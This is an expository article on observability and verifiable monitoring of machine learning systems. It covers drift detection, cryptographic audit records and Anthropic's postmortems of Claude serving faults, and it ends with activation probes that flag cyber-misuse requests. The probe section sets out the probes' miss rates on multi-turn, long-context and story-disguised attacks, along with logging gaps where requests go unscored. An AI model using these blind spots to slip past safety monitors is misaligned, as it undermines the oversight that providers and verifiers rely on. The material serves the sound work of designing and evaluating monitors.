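# Observability of machine learning systems: signals that outsiders can verify

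## What observability means for a learned system

Observability is the degree to which someone outside a system can work out its internal condition from its outputs and records. Rudolf Kalman introduced the term around 1960 in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes. Software engineers later used it more loosely, calling a program observable if its records let them find out why it misbehaved. People who run machine learning systems mostly use this looser sense. Their systems are also software, but part of their behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

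The provider, the organisation that runs the model, wants to observe a learned system to catch faults. A verifier, such as a regulator, a customer or an outside auditor, wants to check the system's conduct without relying on the provider's word. But the provider usually produces the records, so a log that is useful to its engineers can be worthless to a verifier, because the provider could have edited it.

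### From control theory to software

In control theory, a system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do next. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, stressed that an observer generally cannot see the state itself, only outputs. These are "many-to-one functions of the state", so different states can produce the same output. A system is completely observable when a record of its inputs and outputs over some interval is enough to identify its state.

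Linear systems have an exact test for observability. A linear system with state x, input u and output y follows dx/dt = Fx + Gu and y = Hx, where F, G and H are fixed matrices. If it has n state variables, it is completely observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Roughly, H gives the reading, HF gives its rate of change, and rank n means that the readings and their rates of change together determine every state variable.

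*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a small electrical circuit that is not observable. Its state consists of the magnetic flux in a coil, x₁, and the charge on a capacitor, x₂, and its only output is the current flowing in. If both components have a value of one unit, flux and charge decay at the same rate and respond identically to the applied voltage. The current depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂ and the voltage, which the observer knows. The matrix with rows H = (1, −1) and HF = (−1, 1) therefore has rank 1, but observability requires rank 2. Under the same voltage, a circuit that starts with flux 3 and charge 1 always gives the same current as one that starts with flux 5 and charge 3, so a better ammeter could not distinguish them. Kalman's main theorem in that paper shows more generally that the relation between inputs and outputs identifies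 only the part of a system that inputs can influence and outputs reveal.

The rank test needs a linear system and an observer who knows the equations. Production software meets neither condition, and engineers took over Kalman's question without his mathematics. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project that publishes standards for recording what software does, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. That includes questions about "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody foresaw. The raw material is telemetry, data that a running system emits about itself, and it comes in three main forms:

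- A log is a timestamped message about an event: "13:26:23, started GET request for the home page".
- A metric is a number aggregated over a period: 0.4% of requests failed in the last five minutes.
- A trace is the path of one request through the services that handle it: 12 milliseconds in the gateway, then 80 in the backend, then 45 in the database. Each of these steps is a span.

The primer also gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but still unreliable, because clicking on black shoes does not always put black shoes in the cart. In a shop, at least, a programmer can specify the right outcome (the item in the cart is the item clicked) and log an error whenever the two differ.

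### What changes when behaviour is learned

For a learned model, nobody can write a line of code that states the correct output. Suppose a bank trains a classifier on ten years of past loans. The model receives an applicant's income, debts and employment history and returns a probability of default, and the bank's software declines everyone above 10%. The code specifies how to combine the numbers but not which applicants should get a loan, because that depends on whether each person would have repaid.

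A learned system can give a wrong answer without raising an error. Suppose a payroll supplier starts sending a lender monthly income instead of annual income. Every value is still a valid positive number, the model still returns a valid probability, and the server still replies in 40 milliseconds, but creditworthy people are refused loans. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes a general pattern in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, including banks. One participant recalled that the team took a few months to notice that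 a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Monitoring at Anthropic, an AI laboratory, also missed a series of faults in the serving of its Claude models.

Predictions can be checked against what happened, but only when the correct answers, which practitioners call labels, are available. Some arrive late, since a loan granted today may default in three years. Others never arrive, since an applicant whom the bank declined gets no chance to repay. In several of the groups that Leest and colleagues studied, the system's actions likewise hid the outcomes that would have shown whether those actions were right. Some teams use control traffic, a small share of cases for which the model makes a prediction and nobody acts on it. For the bank, this would mean lending to people whom its model rates as bad risks. Participants in two of the seven groups said that regulation or business risk ruled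 out withholding the system's action.

Teams without labels monitor substitute signals, and for them it matters how the world has changed from the training data. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, group the many kinds of change into two. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, as when the bank opens a branch in a university town and gets younger applicants. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a recession makes the same income and debts riskier than before.

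Shankar and Parameswaran propose estimating accuracy without labels by sorting cases into buckets and averaging the buckets' training accuracies, weighted by the number of live cases in each. In their taxi-tip example, if the model was 80% accurate in one neighbourhood and 50% in another, and the live data hold 100 rides from the first and 500 from the second, the estimate is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600, or 55%. The method requires little computation and handles covariate shift, but it assumes that accuracy within each bucket has not changed since training. In a recession, the estimate would therefore remain at 55% while the true accuracy fell.

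The common alternative is a statistical test on each input, comparing live data with training data. It errs in the other direction, raising so many alarms that engineers stop reading them. A model may have thousands of inputs, some of which will always have shifted, and on large datasets the tests detect statistically significant differences that don't matter in practice.

Little is known about how well any of this works in practice. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims come from vendors' websites and similar material, so a provider's statement that it monitors its models is weak evidence that it would notice a fault.

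### Testing, logging, monitoring and observability

People run these four practices together, and the bank's income fault pulls them apart.

Before deployment, the bank checks how often the classifier is right about 5,000 past loans that it held back for testing. The result covers only those loans. They all list annual incomes, so the test won't fail if the supplier later switches to monthly ones. The bank also granted all of them, so the test set includes no applicants whom loan officers rejected.

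Logging means that the software writes a line for each decision, perhaps with the time, applicant number, score and result. The log preserves only the evidence that a programmer thought to include. If the line omits the supplier of the income figure, readers cannot use the log to connect the refusals to that supplier.

Monitoring means watching numbers chosen in advance and raising an alarm when they leave a set range. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Our bank might watch its approval rate, normally 60%, and set the alarm for anything outside 55% to 65%. If the faulty supplier covers 2% of applicants and the model refuses all of them, the rate falls only to about 58.8%, which doesn't trigger the alarm.

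Observability becomes relevant once somebody suspects a problem, for example after a complaint. An engineer may then have a question nobody planned for, such as whether refusals rose after 3 March among applicants whose income data came through one particular supplier, and what values the model received for them. The engineer can answer it only if the records link each score to the exact inputs, their source, the model version and the decision rule in force. Shankar and Parameswaran similarly distinguish monitoring, which tracks predefined metrics, from observability, which lets people ask new questions about a system's past behaviour without gathering new data.

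In five of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, participants had no systematic map of how data flowed through their system. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and another described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a single configuration change.

### Structured signals and the four questions

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation against predefined standards, however opaque its inner workings. It also reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Outsiders need evidence that does not depend on insiders' judgement. The natural unit of such evidence is the structured signal, a record with defined fields and a defined meaning, so that a program can check it against a rule.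 If each record has separate fields for decision number, time, model version, score, threshold and outcome, a program can confirm that every score above the threshold goes with a refusal, which it could not do from notes reading "refused, see file".

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, for example, define fields for recording a call to a language model. These cover the operation, the provider, the model requested, the model used, the reason generation stopped, and the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out. The operation and provider are required. The name of the model used is only recommended, although it may be the most important field for a verifier. Prompts and answers are opt-in, and the document warns that they are likely to contain personal data. The default record therefore shows that a call took place and how long it was, but not its content.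 Leaving out the content is sensible for privacy, but it seriously limits what anyone can check afterwards.

Now suppose that the bank gives a regulator a million structured loan records. The regulator has four separate questions to ask about them.

1. Is the signal unaltered? After a complaint, an employee could change "declined" to "withdrawn by applicant". The regulator needs to know that each record is the same now as when the software wrote it.
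2. Is it complete? The bank could leave out 400 embarrassing refusals and hand over the rest untouched. Every record would be genuine and the collection would still mislead.
3. Was it computed as claimed? The record names model version 7 and a score of 0.08. The bank might have run a cheaper model, or typed in the number by hand.
4. Does it mean what its label says? A field called "income verified" may hold "true" because that is the software's default value. A field called "probability of default" may hold a number that stopped predicting defaults a year ago.

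A yes to one of these questions implies nothing about the others. In the income fault, the records are intact, none is missing, and the approved model did produce each score from the inputs it received, but the scores are wrong because "annual income" no longer contains annual income. Silent failures tend to be of this kind, in which a recorded value no longer means what it is supposed to mean. According to the OpenTelemetry conventions, one of their required fields can also be wrong in this way. Software fills in the provider's name as best it can, but the value "may differ from the actual model provider" because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

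The provider's own engineers can usually assume that no signal has been altered, omitted or falsely computed, and concentrate on what the signals mean. A verifier has to consider all four problems, and cryptography and special hardware help with some of them.

### Hashes, commitments, TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any size. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A regulator who received the hash of a bank's file in January can therefore tell in June whether the file has changed. A Merkle tree, built from hashes of hashes, makes the same check efficient for long lists of records.

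A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. A plain hash can reveal data that is easy to guess, such as a salary, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the published value. A bank committing to salary data therefore hashes it together with a secret random number. The bank can later open the commitment by disclosing the data and the number, but it cannot substitute different data.

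A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running inside. The verifier then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack instead of the bank's description of its software.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The bank could prove to the regulator that the model it committed to in January gives a committed application a score of 0.08, without revealing the model or the application. Unlike a TEE, which relies on hardware, the proof relies on mathematics, but producing it generally takes far more computation than running the model.

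Hashes and commitments help outsiders detect whether a record was altered. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and zero-knowledge proofs help them check whether the provider computed a result as claimed. Completeness is harder to verify with any of these tools, because no hash covers a refusal that the bank never recorded. A proof can also show that the model correctly processed an income of 4,000 without establishing what that number means, such as whether the applicant earns it in a month or a year.

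### Checking data without seeing it

The simplest way for a regulator to check the bank's lending would be to demand all the applications, all the scores and the model. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with this kind of disclosure. The copy problem is that whoever hands over data loses technical control of how the recipient uses it. The bundling problem is that people can seldom share one fact without revealing others. For example, showing a driving licence to prove your age also reveals everything else printed on it. The recursive oversight problem is that appointing a trusted overseer to hold the data creates one more well-informed party who could misuse it.

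Their alternative, structured transparency, enforces an agreement about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. It has five parts, which they illustrate with a letter. The last column applies each part to the loan classifier.

| Part | What it secures | In a letter | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope | A fairness test runs on applications that the auditor never reads |
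| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Published approval rates do not expose any one applicant |
| Input verification | The inputs come from a source that the recipient trusts | The signature | The employer signs the income figure |
| Output verification | The processing ran as agreed | The wax seal | The bank proves that the approved model produced the scores |
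| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has assurance that the agreed use will hold | A safe with a lock that only the recipient can open | Any new query needs the consent of both bank and regulator |

Input privacy, which keeps people from seeing the data during an audit, is easy to confuse with output privacy, which limits what the results reveal about individuals. An auditor's program might run inside sealed hardware, so that no person reads an application, and then report that the approval rate for widowers over 80 in one village was 0%. If only one such man applied, the report reveals that he was refused. Encrypting the applications doesn't prevent this leak, but differential privacy addresses it by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

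Privacy can also conflict with verification. If someone cut the date of birth out of a driving licence to hide the rest, a doorman would not accept it, because nothing would show that the date was genuine. Digital signatures on single attributes avoid this problem because a signed date includes evidence of where it came from. Trask and colleagues describe how this might work for credit scoring. Consumers would supply signed data directly, any tampering would invalidate the signature, and outside auditors would test the scoring algorithm for fairness without it becoming public. They noted in 2020 that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. They also noted that computing on encrypted data takes heavy processing even for simple tasks, while splitting a computation among several parties takes less processing but many more messages.

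Not every case needs all five parts. Trask and colleagues judge that both kinds of verification are probably unnecessary for household energy meters, because nobody gains by falsifying the data. A bank under investigation plainly might gain by falsifying its data, so verification is needed there to check both whether the data was altered and how it was computed on.

In another of their examples, an election gives each voter cryptographic evidence that the final tally includes their vote. The same method could in principle help show that the bank's records are complete, if enough refused applicants check that the records include their refusals.

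The framework does not settle what a signal means. An audit can keep every application private, run exactly as agreed and come with a valid proof, yet still measure fairness in a way that the refused applicants would reject. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools enforce whatever flow of information the designers consider ideal, and they say that one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

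## Faults in serving Claude that monitoring missed

In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The faults were in serving, the software and hardware that carry a user's request to a model and return its answer. User complaints, not the company's own tests, led Anthropic to investigate. The oldest fault ran for about a month before engineers deployed a fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains the faults in more technical detail than the company usually gives.

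### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on three families of chips, each needing its own optimisations. A fault can therefore affect only one group of users.

The earliest of the three faults was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, caused many more short requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The error affected far fewer requests on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and affecting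 under 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout on Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem was published.

On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and picking one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. The postmortem does not include the share of requests affected by this fault.

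The remaining fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method is supposed to err only on improbable tokens, but without the workaround it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

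This bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests a chip processed together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. The postmortem again omits the share of requests affected, and it dates the faulty deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

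### Why the tests missed them

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks (sets of test questions), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these missed the problems users were reporting. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token early in an answer may not lower the benchmark score.

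Averaging scores over all requests also makes a fault that affects few of them harder to detect. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 90% of test questions right and misrouting cuts this to 50%. (Both numbers are invented, since the postmortem does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were.) With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy is 0.992 × 90% + 0.008 × 50% = 89.68%, a fall of 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 points, so chance alone typically changes the score by more than that between runs. The test would need roughly 35,000 questions before a fall of 0.32 points equaled two standard errors.

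At the peak, when the fault affected 16% of requests, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 50% on those requests would lower overall accuracy by 6.4 points. A test of 1,000 questions would reveal this, but only if the questions took the same route through the servers as users' requests. Splitting the results by server type would take far fewer questions, because a gap between 90% and 50% is obvious from 100 questions on each type, but somebody would first have to suspect that the server matters. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

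An average over requests also doesn't show how the damage was spread across users. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. In the invented example, someone who sent 50 requests to the wrong server would get 25 good answers instead of 45, while a colleague would notice nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, a much larger share than any of the figures for requests.

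When complaints began in early August, Anthropic found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change looked routine and the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

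Privacy rules also slowed the search, although the postmortem does not estimate by how many days. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often could not see the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce a bug. Anthropic promised better tools for debugging the cases that users report, and asked users to keep reporting them. Another approach is to compute statistics from conversations that nobody reads, as Google does for its Recorder app.

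### Three more faults in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another run of complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. This time the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results on most tasks with the lower setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It reversed the decision on 7 April.

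The other two are closer to the 2025 faults. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms, and finding the cause took more than a week.

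On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. In this case a suitable test existed, but nobody had run it before release. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems.

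### What other teams record

The focus groups held by Leest and colleagues cover more ordinary systems than Anthropic's, in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each of the seven sessions had four to nine participants and lasted about an hour. Participants described real incidents using a poster that showed the parts of a machine learning system and its surroundings. The researchers asked neutral questions, such as how the incident was discovered, and avoided suggesting kinds of records. They then coded the transcripts to produce a catalogue of what teams systematically capture. Some entries are below, where a "feature" is an input variable, such as a customer's age.

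| What teams record | Example | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction metrics | Share of cases that the model marks as positive | 6 |
| Served-feature metrics | Share of missing values in the inputs that reach the model | 5 |
| Action metrics | How often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcome metrics | Share of customers who go on to buy | 4 |
| Model-serving measures | Response time | 3 |
| Graphs of data operations | Path from source tables to features | 2 |
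| Rules from domain knowledge | Customers are between 18 and 100 years old | 2 |
| Decision-rule versions | Version number of a configuration | 1 |

The researchers did not prompt for particular items, so a low count may only mean that nobody mentioned the item. They also did not check the accounts against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets, and four of the seven sessions involved teams at an early stage of monitoring. The counts are therefore best read as a rough ranking.

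Teams use these records to check whether a system has the intended effect, to detect and locate faults, to find their causes, to verify outputs against what they know of the domain, and to interpret shifts in the data. Prediction metrics serve as the general alarm because trouble almost anywhere upstream eventually changes the predictions. For the same reason, they give little help in finding the source, so teams use other records to narrow it down. One team saw the number of predictions per second fall and discovered that a feature was arriving empty. Another looked at customer subgroups separately and found that all of them had shifted, each in a different way. That pointed to an internal fault rather than a change among customers, and the cause was an outage in a system the team depended on.

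In four sessions, participants described gaps in what teams measure, often where one team's system hands data to another's. When predictions shift and nobody has measured the data at the handover, engineers have to trace the cause by hand. Teams also lack records of outside events, such as a sales campaign or a supply problem, so they ask business analysts to explain a shift. Even when teams have the information, they may not connect it to a shift. One participant said their team tracks configuration versions but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden change in the data. Anthropic had the same difficulty making such a connection on 29 August.

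The review by Naveed and colleagues finds similar gaps in the wider literature. It divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model's own path from input to output, the multi-step workflows of AI agents, serving infrastructure, and the business application. None of its 94 sources covers monitoring for all five layers, and only eight cover four. Serving infrastructure, where Anthropic's load-balancing change caused problems, gets the least attention.

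According to the review, detection and alerting are largely automated, but people still do most of the work of finding causes. The most frequently reported difficulty, named in 31 sources, is locating a fault among interacting components. Ten sources mention privacy, and only six offer any way to address it. The evidence on generative AI is especially thin, since 33 of the 50 sources that cover it are websites for monitoring tools.

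### Delayed labels and data drift

Many of these difficulties would shrink if teams quickly learned which predictions were right. When labels arrive late, the first ones can be misleading. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that delays may differ between groups, for example if a power cut in one neighbourhood stops taxis there from uploading their fares. In lending, a borrower who defaults after six months produces a label long before one who repays over five years, so the first labels from a new group of loans make the group look worse than it is.

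Teams watch for data drift, a change in the distribution of a model's data compared with a reference set, often its training data. Naveed and colleagues count 18 sources that address measuring drift and eight that address missing labels, although more sources report missing labels as a problem. They count only two sources that monitor concept shift.

The population stability index is a common measure of drift. It sorts a variable such as age into bins, often ten, each holding an equal share of the reference data. If bin i contains a share pᵢ of the new data and qᵢ of the reference data, the index is the sum over all bins of (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). Identical distributions give zero, and the standard industry threshold for an alarm is 0.2. But small batches differ from the reference by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, a batch of n records gives an index of about 9/n on average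 even if nothing has changed. The average is about 0.18 for 50 records, which is close to the threshold, and 0.045 for 200.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the effect on a public dataset of adults' incomes with 14 features. Each simulated day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With batches of 50, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, gave hardly any false alarms but also almost always failed to raise an alarm when Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The paper's claim that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms is less credible, because its detailed tables show the same counts with and without them. The result for the stability index fits the arithmetic above and seems reliable.

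A model may perform as well as before even when its data have drifted. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The drift detector picked up the pandemic's first wave, with some delay. But the accuracy of a model that looked for 14 conditions, measured by how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without, barely moved. In further experiments with artificial shifts, average scores across conditions changed little, but scores for single conditions were more sensitive. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that a drift is harmless, because it can hide a change in one part of the data, much as Claude's overall results hid the 0.8% of requests that were bad.

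In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed drift that could not change a model's outputs. They used two X-ray classifiers, each of which turns an image into a list of 1,024 internal numbers, h, and then computes its outputs as Wh + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. If a change δ to h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. The researchers applied such changes in three sizes to both classifiers. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

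Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves, with blur, noise and similar changes, and tried to predict from each signal how much the classifiers' probability estimates had worsened. The average predicted probability worked best. Signals from the internal numbers did no better than guessing the average harm seen in other conditions. Neither classifier had reached the accuracy the researchers required in advance, so the study is much less informative about hospitals than about monitors.

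Some newer methods try to detect only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that provably resists false alarms from harmless shifts, under certain assumptions about how the data shift. Those assumptions matter because no method can rule out every concept shift without labels. Monitoring a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens, is a more direct way to detect harmful changes. But the monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) can also sound an alarm when calibration improves, so an engineer has to inspect the data afterwards to see whether calibration got better or worse.

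Kore and colleagues recommend treating a drift alarm as a reason to pay for fresh labels and measure the model's performance again, which is probably its most defensible use. Monitoring users' requests for drift would not have exposed Anthropic's faults, because the requests were ordinary and the trouble arose after they were received. Checking outputs could have caught some of it, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

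### What outsiders could see

All of these signals come from the provider's own systems and help its own engineers. Claude's users had only the answers they received, their own complaints and whatever Anthropic chose to publish. On 9 September 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models, quoted a notice from Anthropic's status page. According to the notice, a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact had grown from 29 August. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on *Model output quality* (2025), its public page for the incident. It did not publish the figures of 0.8%, 16% and 30% until its postmortem on 17 September.

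Anthropic's figures for misrouted requests may well be right, since it volunteered embarrassing details and its explanation fits the mixed pattern of complaints. But the figures come from server logs that no outsider has checked, and there are no figures for the other two faults. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the list of faults is complete. Re-running prompts may reveal that a model's answers have changed, but it would not confirm how many requests were misrouted.

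Outsiders also could not verify Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Some users had suspected that it did. They could show bad answers, but only Anthropic had the records that might have shown the cause.

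## Signals read from inside a model: probes and written reasoning

The server logs and complaints in the Claude incidents describe a model's inputs and outputs, but a provider can also record what happens in between. While a language model processes a request, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with properties of the request or the answer, such as an attempt to get help with hacking. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score for such a property from the activations. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives monitors a second signal.

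### From an activation to a record

The simplest common design, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline, is a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer. If h is the list of activations for one token, the probe computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations h = (0.5, 2, −1), weights w = (1, 1.5, 0.5), and b = −2, w·h + b is 0.5 + 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 1 and the score is 0.73. Real models have far more activations; Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, has 5,120 per token at each layer.

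To train the probe, engineers collect requests labeled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the model and save the activations. They then adjust w and b to minimize a penalty, leaving the model unchanged. The penalty is −ln(score) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one, so a score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the request was harmful and 1.31 if it was harmless.

A threshold turns the score into an alarm, and choosing it means deciding which errors matter most. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack has a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security has a weight of 2. A provider with other priorities could use the same probe and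 get quite different alarms, so a record containing only "no alarm" is hard to interpret.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes while a model serves users. Its configuration file specifies which activations to capture, at which layers and token positions, and which probe receives them. To be useful to an outsider, a log would also need the same fields as the bank's loan records, such as the score and the threshold, plus the version of the probe. Keeping the activations as well takes a lot of storage. For a conversation of 19,000 tokens, one layer of Beam produces about 195 megabytes at two bytes per number. If a provider keeps only the scores, nobody can recompute them without running the model again.

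Some requests may also have no score. Khatri's library can run a probe inline, where it can stop the request before the next token, or in a separate queue that does not delay the answer. If the queue overflows or an inline probe times out, operators may choose to let the request continue. A complete log therefore needs an entry for each request the probe missed.

### Probes for Gemini and Beam

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The main advantage of probes is their low cost. Using a second language model to read every request could double the cost of serving, whereas a probe reuses activations that the model has already computed and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

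The standard linear probe averages w·h over all tokens, which fails badly on long requests. Suppose w·h is 10 for each of 100 harmful tokens and −1 for each harmless token. The harmful passage averages 10 on its own. When it is placed inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average over the whole request is almost −1, and the probe misses the attack. The researchers' preferred design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Its error rates on some of the test sets appear below, next to those of the averaging probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

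| Error | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
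| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Relying on the highest scores can cause false alarms on long requests, which contain many tokens that might score high by accident. One variant that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long requests. Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. One cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap for most of the settings they compared.

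*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe, built for Beam, that follows whole sessions in which a model works as an agent. The probe carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so each score also reflects what came earlier. The researchers trained it on over a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large Chinese language model calibrated the same way, detected 72.7%. Part of that gap arose because the probe flagged chunks more readily, since it also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The probe still did better at equal false-alarm rates. With a stricter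 threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, its detection rate fell to 65%.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe slowed the model's output by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's chips and by 0.6% when it had an extra chip to itself.

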